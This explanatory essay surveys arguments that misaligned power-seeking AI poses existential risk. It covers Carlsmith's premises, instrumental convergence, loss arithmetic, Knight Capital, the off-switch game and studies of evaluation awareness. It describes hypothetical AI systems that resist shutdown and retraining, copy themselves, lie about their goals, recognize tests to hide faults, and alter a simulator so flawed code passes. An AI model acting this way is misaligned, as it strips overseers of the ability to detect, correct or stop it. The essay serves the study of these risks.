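# Why AI risk arguments single out power-seeking among misaligned behaviors

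## What counts as misaligned power-seeking?

Misaligned power-seeking occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. The term is used in the study of existential risks, which are events that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Many of the philosophers and AI researchers who think advanced AI could cause such an event base their argument on power-seeking in particular.

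AI systems have already caused harm, including deaths, without seeking power. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), mentions pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and generated images that helped misinformation campaigns. The survey explains the focus on power-seeking by arguing that such outcomes, though tragic, fall well short of a global catastrophe, and that an AI system would probably need far more power over the world to cause one.

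The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument its most detailed form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. He deliberately focuses on power-seeking rather than misalignment in general. He allows that a system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but he considers power-seeking the most salient route from unintended AI behavior to existential catastrophe. Misaligned power-seeking is also only one part of AI risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats it as one class of "loss of control" risk and lists misuse by people separately.

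### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a company builds an AI system to make money on the stock market. The system predicts that a share will rise, but the share falls and the company loses money. The system was trying to do what its designers wanted but was wrong about the price. Carlsmith uses this case to illustrate a failure of competence. An AI agent is incompetent when it causes harm through error, ignorance or inconsistency while trying to do what people asked.

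A reckless agent also pursues the task that people gave it, but with too little regard for side effects, permissions or risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described an extreme case in 2019, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the power-seeking argument. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumors, because running trials on everyone is the quickest way to find a cure. The system in Russell's story must already have a great deal of power, since it can reach every human body. A milder example would be a research system that skips the consent forms in a single trial because they slow it down.

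Carlsmith's example of direct harm from a wrong goal is an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system causes this harm using only delegated power, meaning the access, resources and authority that people deliberately gave it. It doesn't try to extend or protect that power.

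The same grid system would be seeking power in a misaligned way if it hacked into outside computers to better calculate how to get electricity to town A, or if it resisted when engineers tried to take the grid away from it. Its goal would be as wrong as before, but in the first case it would be reaching beyond the power delegated to it, and in the second it would be defending that power against its owners.

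These categories partly overlap. Thorstad presents the cancer case as an example of badly specified rewards. On that reading, the system's objective is at fault because it includes "cure cancer quickly" and leaves out everything else people care about. A reckless agent can therefore also be misaligned, but unlike a power-seeking agent, it is not trying to gain or keep power.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the boundary between a wrong goal and poor skill is less firm than the examples suggest. He has no rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives and when to blame something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. In his stock-trading example, given the system's false beliefs about prices, its owners would be better off if it were trying to lose money. In that sense it *is* trying to do something they don't want. Calling it aligned anyway requires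 a common-sense reading of the goals and abilities the designers had in mind, taken together. Carlsmith relies on the intuitive notion, and adds that if it failed, one could drop talk of alignment and speak only of unintended or catastrophic behavior. This does little to weaken his argument, which needs a system that competently pursues power its designers did not want it to have, because clear cases of that are easy to describe.

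### Power, misalignment and catastrophe

Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as anything that is useful in a particular environment to many different agents with many different goals. Today that includes money, computing resources, access, influence and continued operation. Power can also be understood as the number of options open to an agent, and Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name, since "power-seeking" suggests greed and ambition. Power is useful almost by definition, but particular things such as money or computing resources may not be useful to AI systems across many different goals, and the systems may not act to get them.

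Misaligned behavior is unintended behavior that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives, not from a lack of skill or knowledge. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith illustrated the difference with two employees. One gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, and the other cleverly steals the company's money, which is misaligned behavior. It is less clear what counts as unintended when designers think a system may well seek power against their wishes and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith still counts the result as unintended, but admits that this choice isn't particularly principled.

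Other writers define misalignment by a system's goals rather than its behavior. Thorstad, who adopts this usage for simplicity, points out that a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, because its goal is undesirable. Nobody would expect that system to cause a catastrophe. Anyone arguing that misaligned AI poses an existential risk therefore has to specify which misaligned systems are dangerous, and Carlsmith identifies them as the ones that seek power.

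Not every gain of power by an AI system is misaligned. A trading system that earns money for its owners gains a form of power, just as they intended. Carlsmith's examples of misaligned power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, making unauthorized backup copies, lying to people about its goals, and resisting retraining. Even misaligned power-seeking need not be alarming. Carlsmith gives the example, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions.

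The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough; the system has to choose its own actions by way of plans.
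- Its model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would do. It could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it uses that knowledge when it plans.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but models only the board, so it is not strategically aware. The definition does not require a system to be conscious, have a single fixed goal or outperform humans at everything. Carlsmith chose the planning and awareness conditions because an incentive to seek power can influence a system's plans only if the system plans and can recognize the incentive.

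Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example. The other relevant one is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but can no longer steer its own future. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans ought to keep power forever.

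### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith's report assembles these pieces into an argument about the period up to 2070. In plain words:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any of the inputs they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
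4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. As a yardstick Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six conditional probabilities to get an overall estimate. He gave the first premise about 65%. His overall estimate was about 5% when he published the report in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He included the year 2070 to remind readers that many of them should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, but his main reasoning does not depend on it.

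The first two premises are about technology and economics, the third through fifth are about power-seeking, and the sixth is a value judgment.

Premise 3 starts from the difficulty of giving a system the objectives one wants. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game, steered in circles collecting points and never won the race. Second, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but not other situations. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Neither example involves power in any worrying sense. Carlsmith connects faulty objectives to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue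 some of the same means, including power. He argues that if an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, one should expect by default that it will also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs.

He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. A highly capable version of the grid system could plan shrewdly to favor town A without ever considering a plan that involves seeking power. If most misaligned systems were like that, premise 3 would lose its main support, no matter how hard alignment was.

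Premise 4 moves from what systems would do to what deployed systems do, and premise 5 moves from costly incidents to a permanent loss of human control. The step to premise 5 is large, because a grid failure might cost a trillion dollars without bringing humanity any nearer to disempowerment. Systems that seek power may also fail to get it, and Carlsmith thinks people may well contain and correct a series of increasingly serious incidents. On his account, humans could lose control to many competing systems rather than to a single machine, much as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the planet.

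The argument has changed little since. In *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, Carlsmith describes a chapter in the open-access collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) as a shorter version of the report. The premises that Thorstad takes from the chapter match the abstract of the 2021 report almost word for word, including the date 2070, and the definition of misaligned behavior is the same. In both the abstract and the chapter, premise 3 is about the difficulty of building *aligned* systems, and power first appears in premise 4. In the fuller statement given above, which also comes from the 2021 report, power appears in premise 3. Readers of the short form therefore have to supply instrumental convergence themselves to get from premise 3 to premise 4.

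### Where the idea comes from

Bales and colleagues trace the reasoning to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that certain subgoals help an agent achieve a wide variety of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in its standard form in 2012 and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His five convergent subgoals are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better cognitive abilities, better technology, and more resources. Bostrom inferred from their usefulness that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad regards that inference as the weak point, since an agent with several goals may decline to advance one at the expense of the rest. Other researchers have tried to formalize the thesis mathematically.

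Carlsmith keeps the core of this argument but puts less emphasis on a sudden jump in AI abilities, on machines that rapidly improve themselves, and on a single system that dominates the world. He also tries not to rely on the idea that an AI system maximizes a single mathematical function. Some commentators have complained that the case for AI risk drifted as its details changed. Carlsmith sees some drift, but thinks the basic concern that very capable agents with faulty objectives might have default incentives to disempower humans has stayed fairly constant. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, machine learning researchers Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give their own version of the argument, in which systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them through power-seeking strategies.

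The case for treating power-seeking as special rests on three claims. First, a system that seeks power works against people's efforts to notice that it is misbehaving, contain the damage, and change it or shut it down. Second, power helps the system gain more power. Third, power serves so many goals that we can expect systems to seek it even if we don't know their ultimate goals. Each claim could be false even if the others were true. A system might resist shutdown with great skill and still find each further gain in power harder than the last, and neither its resistance nor its gains would matter much to the future if hardly any AI systems had goals that called for power.

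## How does harm from a wrong goal differ from harm through acquired power?

Carlsmith distinguishes the passive damage that broken technology usually does from the damage people would face if they lost control of a capable, power-seeking system, which would work against their efforts to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread or to escape the people cleaning it up. He considers computer viruses and disease-causing organisms a closer comparison because they spread actively, though they lack the intelligence to plan around people.

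Carlsmith argues that the harm done by AI systems that don't seek power is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and that these systems won't try to hold on to that power when people step in. The second point is true by definition, since a system that did try would be seeking power. He concludes that it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

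Saying that harm from a wrong goal is "more easily limited" is a weaker claim than saying it has a strict ceiling, and easier to defend. Delegated power limits what a system can do, but not necessarily all the consequences. The grid system that favors town A can do only what its grid controls allow, but a long blackout could close hospitals that the system doesn't control.

### A loss calculation

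Carlsmith's two points correspond to the two factors in a simple formula:

total loss = damage per day × days until correction

Delegated power limits the first factor, and people's ability to step in limits the second. To illustrate how much each factor matters, suppose a faulty AI system costs its owner $10 million a day.

| Case | Damage per day | Days until correction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
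| Passive fault | $10 million | 3 | $30 million |
| Protected fault | $10 million | 60 | $600 million |
| Protected and growing fault | $10 million at first, doubling every 10 days | 60 | about $9.1 billion |

In the first row, nothing resists the owner, who notices the fault, finds its cause and fixes it on the third day. The system in the second row does no more damage per day, and the loss is 20 times larger only because the system prevents its owner from correcting it for another 57 days. This step depends on the assumption that it can.

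The third row adds the assumption that the system keeps gaining power and that its gains double the daily damage every ten days. If the growth is smooth, the total is $10 million × (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2⁶ − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693 and the exponent is the number of doublings in 60 days. By the last day the damage reaches $640 million a day, and about half of the total loss occurs in the last ten days. Rivals and physical limits might slow real growth long before then.

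Growth adds little damage if the system isn't also protected from correction. If the damage doubled every 10 days but the owner still fixed the fault on day 3, the loss would be about $33 million instead of $30 million. On these numbers, a system that gains power quickly but that anyone can switch off is not much worse than a passive fault.

The calculation also shows that passive harm has no fixed limit. A constant loss of $10 million a day reaches $9.1 billion after about two and a half years if nobody notices or nobody acts. The argument that direct harm stays manageable therefore assumes that people are watching and can find the cause. It also assumes that they can repair the damage afterward, which is reasonable for financial losses but not for deaths.

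### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. This was a failure of competence, since the program wasn't an AI system and had no wrong goal. But it still shows what an automated system can do with only the power delegated to it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an incomplete update, in which a technician copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The routine had once included a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the routine, so the eighth server kept sending orders even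 after the customer's order was complete.

While handling 212 small customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure.

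Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight had deliberately given the program access to the market without working out how much damage that access allowed. The losses ended because staff corrected the problem, stopping the program while it was still sending orders.

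Staff also struggled to correct the error. An internal system sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The program did nothing to resist correction, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

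The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes Knight as on the edge of bankruptcy. According to the financial technology news site Finextra, investors rescued it before it merged with a competitor, Getco. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. This direct harm was large for a single company, but it was over within an hour and came nowhere near threatening humanity.

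### Bostrom's two kinds of malignant failure

Bostrom describes several ways a superintelligent system could cause an existential catastrophe, two of which illustrate the difference between harm from a wrong goal and harm through acquired power. In the first, which he calls *perverse instantiation*, the system causes harm by fulfilling its goal as its designers wrote it. John Danaher's summary of the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make people smile. Its designers imagine that it will tell jokes, but it paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile because that is more efficient. If the designers rule out interfering with facial muscles, the system can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

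In *infrastructure profusion*, the goal looks harmless and the harm comes from the resources the system uses up. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could harm people without aiming to, because they are made of matter it could use and depend on resources it could take. A system whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might turn the solar system into computing hardware.

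Bostrom argues that even a modest goal, such as making one million paperclips, could lead to the same outcome, because the system could never be completely certain that it had reached the target. It would go on making paperclips, or building computers to check its count, to remove any remaining doubt.

Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation, and both require a great deal of power to cause harm on a global scale. A system with the goal of making people smile could freeze every face on Earth into a smile only if it had access to every face. A photo-editing program with the same goal could only add smiles to pictures. The perverse goal may be enough to explain why the outcome is bad, but not why it is global. In the paperclip case, the goal also gives the system a reason to acquire power, since more resources always mean more paperclips.

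Both examples also start from a very capable system. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists two features of malignant failures: people get no second try, and they have already succeeded in building an unprecedentedly competent agent. In the loss calculation, having no second try means that correction never comes. Bostrom argues that it might not come because a system could understand what its designers meant and pretend to care about it until it was strong enough to stop them from interfering. Danaher accepts that such scenarios are possible but is unsure what standard to use in judging how likely they are. The examples are thought experiments, so they can't settle that question.

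### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In his *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed that the best strategy for pursuing a misaligned goal tends to be catastrophic for people because it involves gaining power. This would explain why so many different wrong goals seem to end in the same kind of disaster.

Turner counts an event as a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for almost everyone, whatever they want. He supports the conjecture with two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain fairly good as long as they keep control over the future. People value different things in different places, so a terrible event in one place doesn't prevent them from building something good elsewhere. The second is that, realistically, agents have an incentive to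 take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.

Competition for resources connects a wrong goal to the loss of human control. Turner imagines two agents that each get a reward for drinking coffee. Their goals look identical on paper, but each agent wants the coffee for itself, so they compete. Agents can compete for land, energy and computing hardware in the same way. If one agent fortifies a piece of land to keep everyone else out, it preserves all of its own options, including giving the land back, while everyone else loses theirs. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would come into conflict even without hostility, because they would get in each other's way.

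Turner grants several exceptions to his conjecture. Some misaligned goals are best served by doing nothing, and a system with such a goal would be harmless. A system that valued hurting people for its own sake would be catastrophic, but not because it sought power. An AI system could also mismanage an electrical grid and set off a nuclear war without seeking power. He limits the conjecture to the real world and to similarly complex environments with several agents, so a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is not a counterexample.

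The power-grid exception matters most because it is direct harm on a catastrophic scale. Turner answers that such accidents can happen but that nothing pushes agents toward them. Most goals don't push a system toward accidentally starting a nuclear war, but a great many give it a reason to collect resources. This argument is about which catastrophes to expect from agents that are good at pursuing their goals, so it is much less reassuring about agents that are bad at it.

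The conjecture is also unproven, and it concerns the *best* strategy for a goal, which a real system may never find. Turner has since added a warning to his essay, which treats reward functions, the scoring rules used to train AI systems, as if they specified a system's goals. He now considers this a serious misconception. In his later view, reward shapes a system's behavior during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal. Even if seizing power were the best strategy for some reward function, a system trained on that function might not try to do it.

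### Wrong goals with control already in hand

The strongest challenge to the contrast is a proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) that an incomplete goal can be enough to cause unlimited loss, even in a model where nothing seeks power.

The model has a human, a robot and a world with *L* attributes. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but physical limits mean that past some point, more of one requires less of another. She gives the robot an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise that objective as far as possible.

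Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure.

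Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The total value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The system keeps going because its score, the sum of revenue and engagement, is still rising. It stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start, although the system's score has risen from 2 to about 14.1.

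Their first theorem generalizes the end of this story. If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

That may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is unlimited. First, for any given level of utility, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. (Technically, the set of possible states at or above each level must be compact.) Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the robot eventually drives the human's utility below any given level, whatever method it uses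 to optimize. In the illustration above, the floor of 0 kept the loss small.

The robot in this model can already bring about any physically possible state of the world, while the human can change nothing except through the robot, so the robot has no need to acquire power. The theorem describes what a wrong goal does once a system has complete control, but it doesn't explain how a system would get that control. An actual recommendation system can make a feed less diverse, but it can't drain a city's water supply to sell more advertising. Its limited power keeps most of the things people care about from falling very far, so the second condition fails for them. Read this way, the result supports both Carlsmith's claim about delegated power and the less comfortable conclusion that a system doesn't need to seek power if people hand it over.

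In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes and know their environment well enough to find the best strategy. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply an enormous amount of information about their preferences to make such an agent safe. Any particular safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designers must list many alternatives. The amount of information grows with the number of alternatives and with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. For a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions because doing serious damage takes skill.

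In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. It does this with the access its owner gave it, and the result could be a catastrophic blackout. Changing the simulator also disables one of the tests that would have alerted the owner, which delays correction even though the agent is trying to raise its score, not to keep power.

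The proof has important limits. It assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. Human preferences are more regular than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work. They define "catastrophe" as a result below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what people could expect from an agent that knew nothing. That covers much more than existential catastrophe. Since the agent can choose any available strategy, the theorem doesn't establish whether the damage would come from power the agent was given or power it acquired.

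Both groups of researchers also find ways to avoid the bad outcome. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make even a flawed objective useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human intervene at regular intervals, either to give the robot a new objective or to switch it off. If the robot might wreck something valuable at once for a tiny gain, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately, which brings her no benefit. But if it doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react, she can keep redirecting it toward what she currently cares about most, and her situation steadily improves. This works only if the robot doesn't hinder her ability to change its objective, which a robot that sought to keep its power would have a reason to do.

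## Why is a power-seeking system harder to correct?

The safeguard in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model works only if the robot lets the human change its goal. Most technology meets that condition without special design. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith observed that a crashed plane just "sits there having crashed".

A power-seeking system has a reason to resist attempts to contain it, because it would lose power if they succeeded. Carlsmith calls the relationship between such a system and people adversarial, and says people have basically never faced this problem with a technology. He thinks the closest comparison may be computer security, where defenders have to anticipate an attacker's strategies.

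### Noticing, containing and fixing

Correction means noticing a problem, containing it and fixing it, and an opponent can weaken each step.

Unlike the faulty program at Knight Capital, where staff overlooked 97 emails about the problem, a power-seeking system that understands its situation has a reason to leave as little evidence as possible. Carlsmith expects that as such systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they will, other things equal, misbehave less often in ways that people would detect and correct. He adds that people may also get better at detecting misbehavior.

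An intelligent opponent might respond to a barrier by looking for a new route, which polluted groundwater doesn't do, so people trying to contain it would have to guard routes it hasn't yet tried. It also matters how early they notice the problem. In Carlsmith's examples, a lab that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down, but a system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world could be very hard to eradicate.

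A system can resist correction, and it can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Developers often correct an AI system by training it further. In Carlsmith's example, trainers who penalize a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or they may only teach it not to tell lies they would detect. In the second case, its behavior looks better, but its objectives are as faulty as before and the next problem is harder to notice.

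A power-seeking system leaves less room for trial and error, which is how engineers made planes and rockets safer. Carlsmith compares powerful misaligned systems to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone if it escaped. He argues that a building that stores such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though nobody expects this of a bridge.

### Testing a system that can recognize a test

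Suppose an AI system has a fault that occurs at random in 1% of uses, and engineers run 500 tests. The probability that the fault never appears is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so they have a 99.3% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing works here because the fault occurs as often in tests as in real use.

Now suppose the system recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves well in those. The fault can appear only in the other 1%, and it occurs in 1% of those, or one test in 10,000. The probability of seeing it at least once in 500 tests falls to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers would need about 50,000 tests to raise it back to the original 99.3%. If the system never mistakes real use for a test, it still fails in 1% of real uses, or about 10,000 times in a million.

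| Share of tests the system recognizes | Chance of seeing the fault in 500 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| 50% | 91.8% |
| 90% | 39.4% |
| 99% | 4.9% |

Testing therefore still works fairly well against a system that recognizes only some of the tests, but a clean result is much weaker evidence if the system might recognize nearly all of them. Suppose the engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that the system has the fault. If the fault would strike at random, 500 clean tests should lower that to about 0.7%. If a faulty system would recognize 99% of the tests, the same result should lower it only to about 49%.

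Tests can also miss a passive fault when they leave out the conditions that trigger it. But those conditions don't change in response to the tests, so engineers can find the fault by testing more widely.

A system can defeat a test without planning to. Carlsmith cites a simulation by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and keep replicating elsewhere. When Ofria randomized the test inputs, the organisms evolved a new strategy that got some of them through. None of this required the organisms to understand the test, because Ofria's rule deleted those that failed and kept those that passed. An AI developer who discards every version of a model that misbehaves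 in tests could be selecting in the same way.

### Do current models recognize tests?

Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. Some of the early evidence came from models' own remarks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In up to a third of its test runs for scheming, Apollo observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reasoning about whether it was being evaluated. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

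Such remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognize that they are being tested. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they didn't clearly behave as though they were unaware of them.

Li and colleagues therefore measured the ability by asking models about 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. Questions that get accurate answers from one model can get answers little better than chance from another, so the researchers chose the best set for each model.

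Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Even 0.89 is well short of the near-perfect recognition in the testing calculation. If the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model at that level that recognized 99% of tests would also mistake about 72% of real uses for tests. It would behave well in those uses too, so its failure rate in real use would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. That reduction protects people much more from frequent small harms than from a system that needs only one good opportunity.

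Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which remains untested. Their examples of real use come from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

How easily a model recognizes a test depends partly on the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated workplace, the models could barely tell the resulting records from records of real work. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test 62% of the time, compared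 with 50% for guessing.

The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, because many of the behaviors they look for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems. A well-informed model might suspect a test no matter how realistic the details are.

The same experiments show why a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it is unaware of being tested. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written-out reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage tests from real use. The researchers found no sabotage by any model, but they caution that a model might attempt it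 only when highly confident that it would not be caught.

Other developers and researchers have run into the same gap between what models recognize and what they mention:

- In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the best classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.
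- The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned tests in safety evaluations and in real use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they describe the rates as consistent except in one evaluation, but add that a lack of such remarks isn't evidence that a model is unaware.
- Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

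Researchers have a harder time establishing whether models act on what they recognize. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-relevant behavior changed. This is causal evidence that recognizing a test affects what a model does, but it doesn't show that the models were protecting their power. A model might behave better in a test because it has learned what testers reward, or worse because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

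### The off-switch game

A system that people have caught misbehaving could still resist being switched off. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after shutdown, so the system would have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to study what sort of objective would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

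The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much she would value a particular action. Call that value *U*, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once**, without giving the human a chance to stop it. The payoff is *U*.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
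- **Propose the action and wait.** If the human allows it, the payoff is *U*. If she switches the robot off, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *U* is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

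Waiting is the best choice because the robot learns from the human's decision. A perfectly rational human presses the switch only if the action is bad for her, so stopping it serves the robot's own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad.

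The reason to wait can disappear when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, regardless of the stakes. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so acting at once is better when *e* is above 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be better when *e* is above 5%. In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error removes its reason to wait.

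Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. The danger is a machine that is wrongly confident it knows better than an adult. Designers can't avoid this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be useful. Later work allows for other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a general rule for the robot's choice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants also has less reason to defer.

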